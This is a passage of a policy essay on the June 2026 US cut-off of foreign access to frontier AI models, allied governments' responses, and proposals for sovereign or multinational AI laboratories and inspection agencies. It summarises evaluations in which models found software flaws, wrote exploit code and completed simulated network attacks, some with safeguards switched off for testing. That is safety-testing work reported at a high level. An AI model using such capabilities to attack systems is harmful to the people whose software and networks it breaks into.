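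Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept very little dangerous capability from foreigners.

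Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

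On the same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

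OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". So formally, OpenAI had agreed to a request, while Anthropic had obeyed an order. Foreign users could get neither company's best model.

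### What allied governments did

Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Canada was among them (Rieger and Soltys, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). The order reportedly cut off America's closest intelligence partners and even Britain's AI Security Institute (Digital Watch, *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*).

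After the cut-off, a German member of the European Parliament said the United States was treating Europe as an enemy, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of depending too much on particular models (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

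France acted fastest. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI and a chatbot, built on Mistral's models, for about a million civil servants. He also said the domestic intelligence agency would replace Palantir, an American software company, with the French supplier ChapsVision. He linked that decision to the cut-off, saying France could not rely on the goodwill of partners capable of such a thing, according to Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision*.

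The cut-off may not have caused much of this. Four days is a short time to design a national AI programme. According to an AFP report carried by Zeta, the chatbot had already been trialled, and the head of France's main business association described the money as in line with the country's "very limited means". Germany's domestic intelligence service had switched from Palantir to the same French company weeks earlier.

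The EU's largest plan also predates the cut-off. On 3 June the Commission published a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not decided how to fund the package, and that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement. The cut-off strengthened the case for these plans, but there is little sign that it increased their funding.

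European institutions also kept seeking access to the American models. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 to test before the model's launch on 1 September, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. These reports do not show that the June order led to Anthropic's decision, but the decision is a direct loss to international safety work, and a more concrete one than anything Frazier documents.

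### Whether safety controls feed the demand for sovereignty

Lecornu's statement is good evidence that the cut-off strengthened at least one government's case for sovereign AI. The history of satellite navigation suggests that the effect could last. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years before stopping in 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls something everyone depends on, even its friends will duplicate it, because no assurance is fully credible.

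The comparison is imperfect because a navigation satellite gives much the same service for years, while a frontier model is out of date within months. A country that wants its own model must keep paying for new ones, so many countries may complain about dependence but accept it. The French and European budgets are consistent with that.

The allies' complaints were also mostly about how the United States acted. It published no criteria, gave no warning and at first made no exception for allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the policy's volatility undercuts global safety and governance. Controls with published thresholds, advance notice and guaranteed access for allied testers would give other governments less reason to reduce their dependence on the United States. If the lesson of GPS holds, such controls would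 not remove that reason entirely.

Some governments may seek protection by making a cut-off more damaging to Washington or to the companies. Forethought, for example, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access. That would also give more states sites to inspect. But the order of June 2026 bound Anthropic regardless of what it had promised its customers, and a contract with a company would offer little protection against another such order.

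### How much a cut-off costs

How much a government should spend to avoid another cut-off depends on what it would lose. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie analysis (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), describes four scenarios that differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. It calls them Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

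In the Chokepoint World scenario, huge amounts of compute bring fast, dramatic gains, and the leading laboratories prevent others from copying their methods. The best models are therefore much better than open-weight ones, and the United States has both the means and the motive to ration access to its best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of such a regime in the events of June 2026. They advise middle powers to find a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. If the gap between the best models and open-weight ones is small, a cut-off is mostly an inconvenience, because users can switch.

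The general gap between open-weight and closed models is currently small when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) estimated the lag from benchmark scores published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Lags of this size are acceptable for a ministry that wants help with paperwork.

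The gap in usefulness can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag means twice as large a gap in capability. The open alternative also depends on China, which could restrict its companies' future releases. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, but a government relying on them would fall further behind each month.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order. Epoch AI estimated the gap there at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the British and American institutes tested an earlier open model, Kimi K3, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser engine. Kimi K3 never used a flaw to run its own code, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of them. On a simulated company network, it completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, compared with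 six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A country that turns to such a model after losing access to an American one may therefore get a weaker defensive tool with fewer barriers to misuse. Washington has its best safety argument for restricting its models in cybersecurity, but a restriction there would also harm its allies the most.

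## Proposals for a joint frontier laboratory, or "CERN for AI"

Countries that cannot afford a frontier model alone could build one together. This idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in the 1950s to share equipment none could easily buy alone. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes the early call for an AI equivalent to a single advocate, Professor Gary Marcus. Ursula von der Leyen later adopted the phrase in her programme for the European Commission's 2024–2029 term.

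People now use the name "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a laboratory that trains frontier models from one that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. The laboratory's effect on the AI race depends most on whether it would replace the leading companies, compete with them or only study their models.

### Replacing the leading companies

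Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a growing coalition of companies and countries to merge their work into one civilian project. Under the plan he sets out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the partners would first build chips and data centres secure enough to prevent theft of the models. Next they would work out how to keep very capable systems safe. They would wait until both steps were done before scaling AI far beyond human intelligence and distributing the benefits. He puts security first because reckless groups would probably steal any capabilities the project developed without it.

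Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging frontier AI projects. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company today, and it may not be the one with the most capable model. Close competition also leaves companies no time to be careful, whereas a project far ahead of all others could slow down when it needed to. Brundage isn't sure this is the right plan and says nobody has worked it out in enough detail for governments to act on.

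The plan works only if outsiders cannot catch up. Brundage would rely on the project's computing power and perhaps on limiting how many people know each technique. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* instead proposes giving a Multilateral AGI Consortium a legal monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, while most other AI research would continue as before. Somebody would have to enforce that monopoly. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an inspection agency that would let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they made verifiable commitments to use it safely. The agency would also supervise how the joint laboratory shared its models.

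Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In the same interview, he was asked whether he would support a pause if every other major company were willing. He answered "I think so", though getting every other company to agree would be hard.

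A shared centre for safety research would be much easier to set up. Chatham House discusses a "CERN for AI" of this kind and notes that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI. Such a centre would not add a competitor to the race. But like the national safety institutes, it would need access to companies' models, and the companies could refuse.

### A European design

Most of the recent plans are for a new laboratory that would catch up with the leaders. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a detailed plan. The laboratory would need an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would fund it. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, Britain,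 Switzerland and Canada.

The laboratory would borrow its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, while in-house teams would handle sensitive work and the largest models. At least a quarter of spending would go to basic research, including work on understanding and predicting AI systems. A board of national political representatives would decide major questions by supermajority, with votes weighted partly by each country's investment, but it would not handle daily management.

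Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to be capable of advancing the frontier eventually, but do not expect it to lead the world from the start. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a developer with relatively modest resources can still compete.

### The Blueprint's case for pooling

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, argues for a wider partnership. It addresses middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", and compares four ways for such a country to get advanced AI.

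| Option | Near the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Vulnerable to a cut-off | Cheap at first, with costly dependence later |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Reduces dependence but doesn't end it | Low direct cost |
| Back a national champion | Behind, with scattered efforts | Partly | Expensive for each country |
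| Join a multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes, through shared control | Shared costs |

The comparison is skewed in the partnership's favour because it judges the other three options as they work today and the partnership as its designers hope it will work. Elsewhere in the memo, Abecassis and colleagues write that some open models trail by only three months in certain capabilities. They also acknowledge in their notes that every option depends in practice on American chips, so a partnership would still be exposed to Washington, though at a different point in the supply chain.

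Their economic argument for pooling is sound. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, so each additional partner lowers the others' share. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country pays roughly in proportion to its own use. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to about $21 billion.

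Pooling computing power might not be enough. By Abecassis and colleagues' count of large clusters in October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Their combined total was therefore about 7% of the American one. For this reason, Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to invest much more and to bet on new methods that need less computing power.

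Proponents of a joint laboratory are more confident about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, and citations do not measure the engineering skill that large training runs require.

### The Moonshot

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June 2026 cut-off, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves unreliable, a country needs its own frontier model and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

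| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep public support, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | 3 |

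The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. Even so, his plan is much larger than the European one. At his prices, the €25 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues set aside for data centres would buy roughly 300,000 chips, a tenth of the number he thinks necessary.

Much of the gap arises because the estimates cover different things. The Blueprint's $21 billion is the price of one leading cluster. Leicht includes everything a leading laboratory does over four years, including failed experiments, further training after the main run and the AI agents that now write much of a laboratory's code. He considers the low costs cited for Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run. He also points out that xAI rents computing power to Anthropic and that Meta is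 struggling despite its wealth. His estimate is more plausible as the price of staying at the frontier, though staying slightly behind could cost less.

He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be valuable members, but he doubts they would risk their security ties with Washington. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably, because the United States would probably try to lure them away one at a time. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch.

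The plan also needs a way to keep American chips coming, and Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, members would withhold things that American AI companies need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. He expects Nvidia, which depends on that supply chain, to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. He considers this a very risky bet, partly because it uses bargaining power that members could have used for something else.

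Memory chips would be one of the shield's most powerful parts, but South Korea makes many of them and Leicht does not expect it to join. Withholding new chipmaking machines would take time to have an effect, because factories could keep using the ones they have. An American ban on chip sales, by contrast, would halt the project's expansion almost at once.

Leicht offers the essay both as a plan and as a demonstration of why the plan would fail, and concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He thinks few cabinets would stake $500 billion on a technical bet they still regard as speculative.

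### What the EU has paid for

The EU's main step towards frontier-scale computing is its plan for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. DW (2026) reported that €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and any more depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Even with matching funds, the EU's commitment is less than half of one per cent of Leicht's budget.

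Europe's plan for seven AI gigafactories calls for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. Together they would hold at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht wants for a single project. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips would still be American.

The gigafactories would not be a joint laboratory either. Private consortia would build and run them, and the EU's supercomputing body and participating states would buy computing time on them for public and private users, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that eighteen member states have signed the purchasing agreement. A joint laboratory could become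 a customer but would still need its own researchers, management and budget.

The schedule has slipped too. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. The Commission now aims to have the sites working by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In November 2026 the organisers extended the bidding deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists 4 February 2027 as the last closing date. The organisers have apparently not chosen any sites yet.

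The EU and participating countries have put more money, over €2.6 billion according to EU Reporter, into smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers and into the national centres linked to them. These help start-ups and university researchers but are too small for frontier training. Leicht says the gigafactories and the EU's frontier AI initiative were good ideas that the Commission weakened until they lost their ambition. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, likewise accuses the Commission of diluting the terms it borrows, and calls on willing states to found a real CERN for AI themselves.

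### Which mergers slow the race

A joint laboratory could reduce racing by turning several competitors into one, but in the 2013 race model the effect depends on which teams merge. With three teams at capabilities of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0, and enmity at its maximum, the risk of disaster is 80%. If the top two merge into a team with a capability of 1.6, its lead over the third team is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. Brundage wants this kind of merger.

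A merger of middle powers could instead raise the risk. With teams at 1.6, 1.0 and 0.9, the risk is 40%. If the two weaker teams merge and reach 1.4, it rises to 80%, even though there is one fewer competitor. The European design and the Blueprint would have this effect only if they got close to the leaders.

Leicht's plan might also antagonise the United States, because it relies on threatening the American chip supply. The threat is defensive, but officials in Washington could easily see it as an attempt to hold their AI industry hostage.

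A newcomer could offset some of this risk by being careful, if its rivals believed that it was. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would draw scarce researchers away from less careful companies, which would push those companies to improve. The European design's fixed minimum for basic research is a more credible signal than a general promise, because outsiders could check the accounts. Leicht says little about safety beyond proposing that governments have influence over the project's safety policy.

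Shared ownership would probably also spread capabilities more widely. Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to struggle to agree to withhold the technology. This difficulty protects countries from a cut-off like the one in June 2026, but it could make a dangerous model harder to contain.

### Following a few months behind

A cheaper project could aim to be a fast follower, staying a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier. Writers at Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy, recommend staying several tiers behind to keep some choice of supplier in an uncertain market. A commenter who had co-written an earlier CERN for AI paper said they had lost faith in a public laboratory that competes directly at the frontier, but was also sceptical of relying on open models.

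Leicht argues against a fast-follower strategy whether or not the United States restricts access to its best models. If it does, a follower cannot study those models or train on their answers, and second place would offer little protection anyway. If access stays open, a country is better off importing the best models and spending the money on using them well.

The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, such as a temporary loss of access. The June 2026 cut-off lasted less than three weeks. A domestic model a few months behind the frontier could keep essential services running through a similar interruption, even if it could not make up for permanently losing access to frontier models. Leicht himself accepts that follower models weaken American bargaining power and suit work with confidential data. He supports encouraging them through ordinary economic policy, without a project costing hundreds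 of billions.

Abecassis and colleagues instead expect security agencies to stop developers from releasing open models once the models become dangerous enough, which would leave countries that depend on them further behind. A year after they wrote, the general gap was still only about three months, so it had not yet widened as they feared.

Followers also affect safety if they release their models' weights. When a company discovers a dangerous capability and restricts access to it, defenders have until a comparable open model appears to fix the weaknesses that the capability exposes. In cybersecurity, they currently have about six or seven months. A new laboratory that published everything would roughly halve that time if it were three months behind the leading company, but would not shorten it if it were nine months behind. As a partial remedy, Petropoulos and colleagues propose that their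 laboratory publish its early models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and sell access to the most dangerous ones without releasing their weights.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

A new laboratory would do little for safety if the main obstacle is weak enforcement rather than a lack of research. Companies have already promised to hold back models whose risks they cannot control, but nobody can make them keep that promise, and adding another developer would not change that. A merger would slow the race most, but it would require fierce rivals to give up their independence. A new laboratory would be easier for politicians to support, but it would probably trail behind existing developers. On this view, governments should work on binding red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an agency to check compliance.

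The usual model for an AI inspection agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects civilian sites for signs of weapons work. An AI agency's inspectors would look for large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the goal as assuring governments that nobody carries out unsafe or secret frontier training without their knowledge. The paper also considers national regulation, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies.

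Unlike a catch-up laboratory, this approach would restrain the companies that are in the lead, and it would cost far less than €30 billion. But it faces much the same political obstacle as a merger. The US government has resisted international regulation and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, and a red line that the two leading countries refuse to accept would restrain few of the developers that matter.

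The historical record is mixed on whether the rules or the agency should come first. Governments agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added specific limits two years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, began work in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. A modest inspection body could therefore start with willing countries and gain powers later.

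Supporters of a laboratory reply that countries without a frontier model will have little say in any treaty. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would give its members more weight in negotiations, even if it never took the lead in AI, and help them stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone. This is plausible because a country with its own model can refuse a bad offer. But a model that trails far behind is a weak fallback, and the leaders could settle the rules among themselves in the years it takes to build a better one.

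### Leverage without a laboratory

Middle powers already have some bargaining power without a model of their own, for example through their place in the chip supply chain or the size of the European market. For now, Leicht prefers that they use such strengths to secure access to American models, attract American investment and make the American AI industry depend on its allies. This would cost a small fraction of $500 billion and add no competitor to the race.

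Pooling this leverage would still be difficult. If members threatened to withhold chipmaking machines, the Dutch government would take much of the risk while every member shared the benefit, so the others would need to promise it compensation if Washington retaliated. Leicht also doubts that economic incentives can reliably bind the US administration, given how abruptly it acted in June 2026, so members would need to be able to respond quickly if it broke an agreement.

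Besides access, a coalition could demand that its safety institutes test American models before release, or that the United States accept inspections of large training runs. Pre-release testing is the more realistic demand, because some American companies already allow it and it would not require the United States to slow down.
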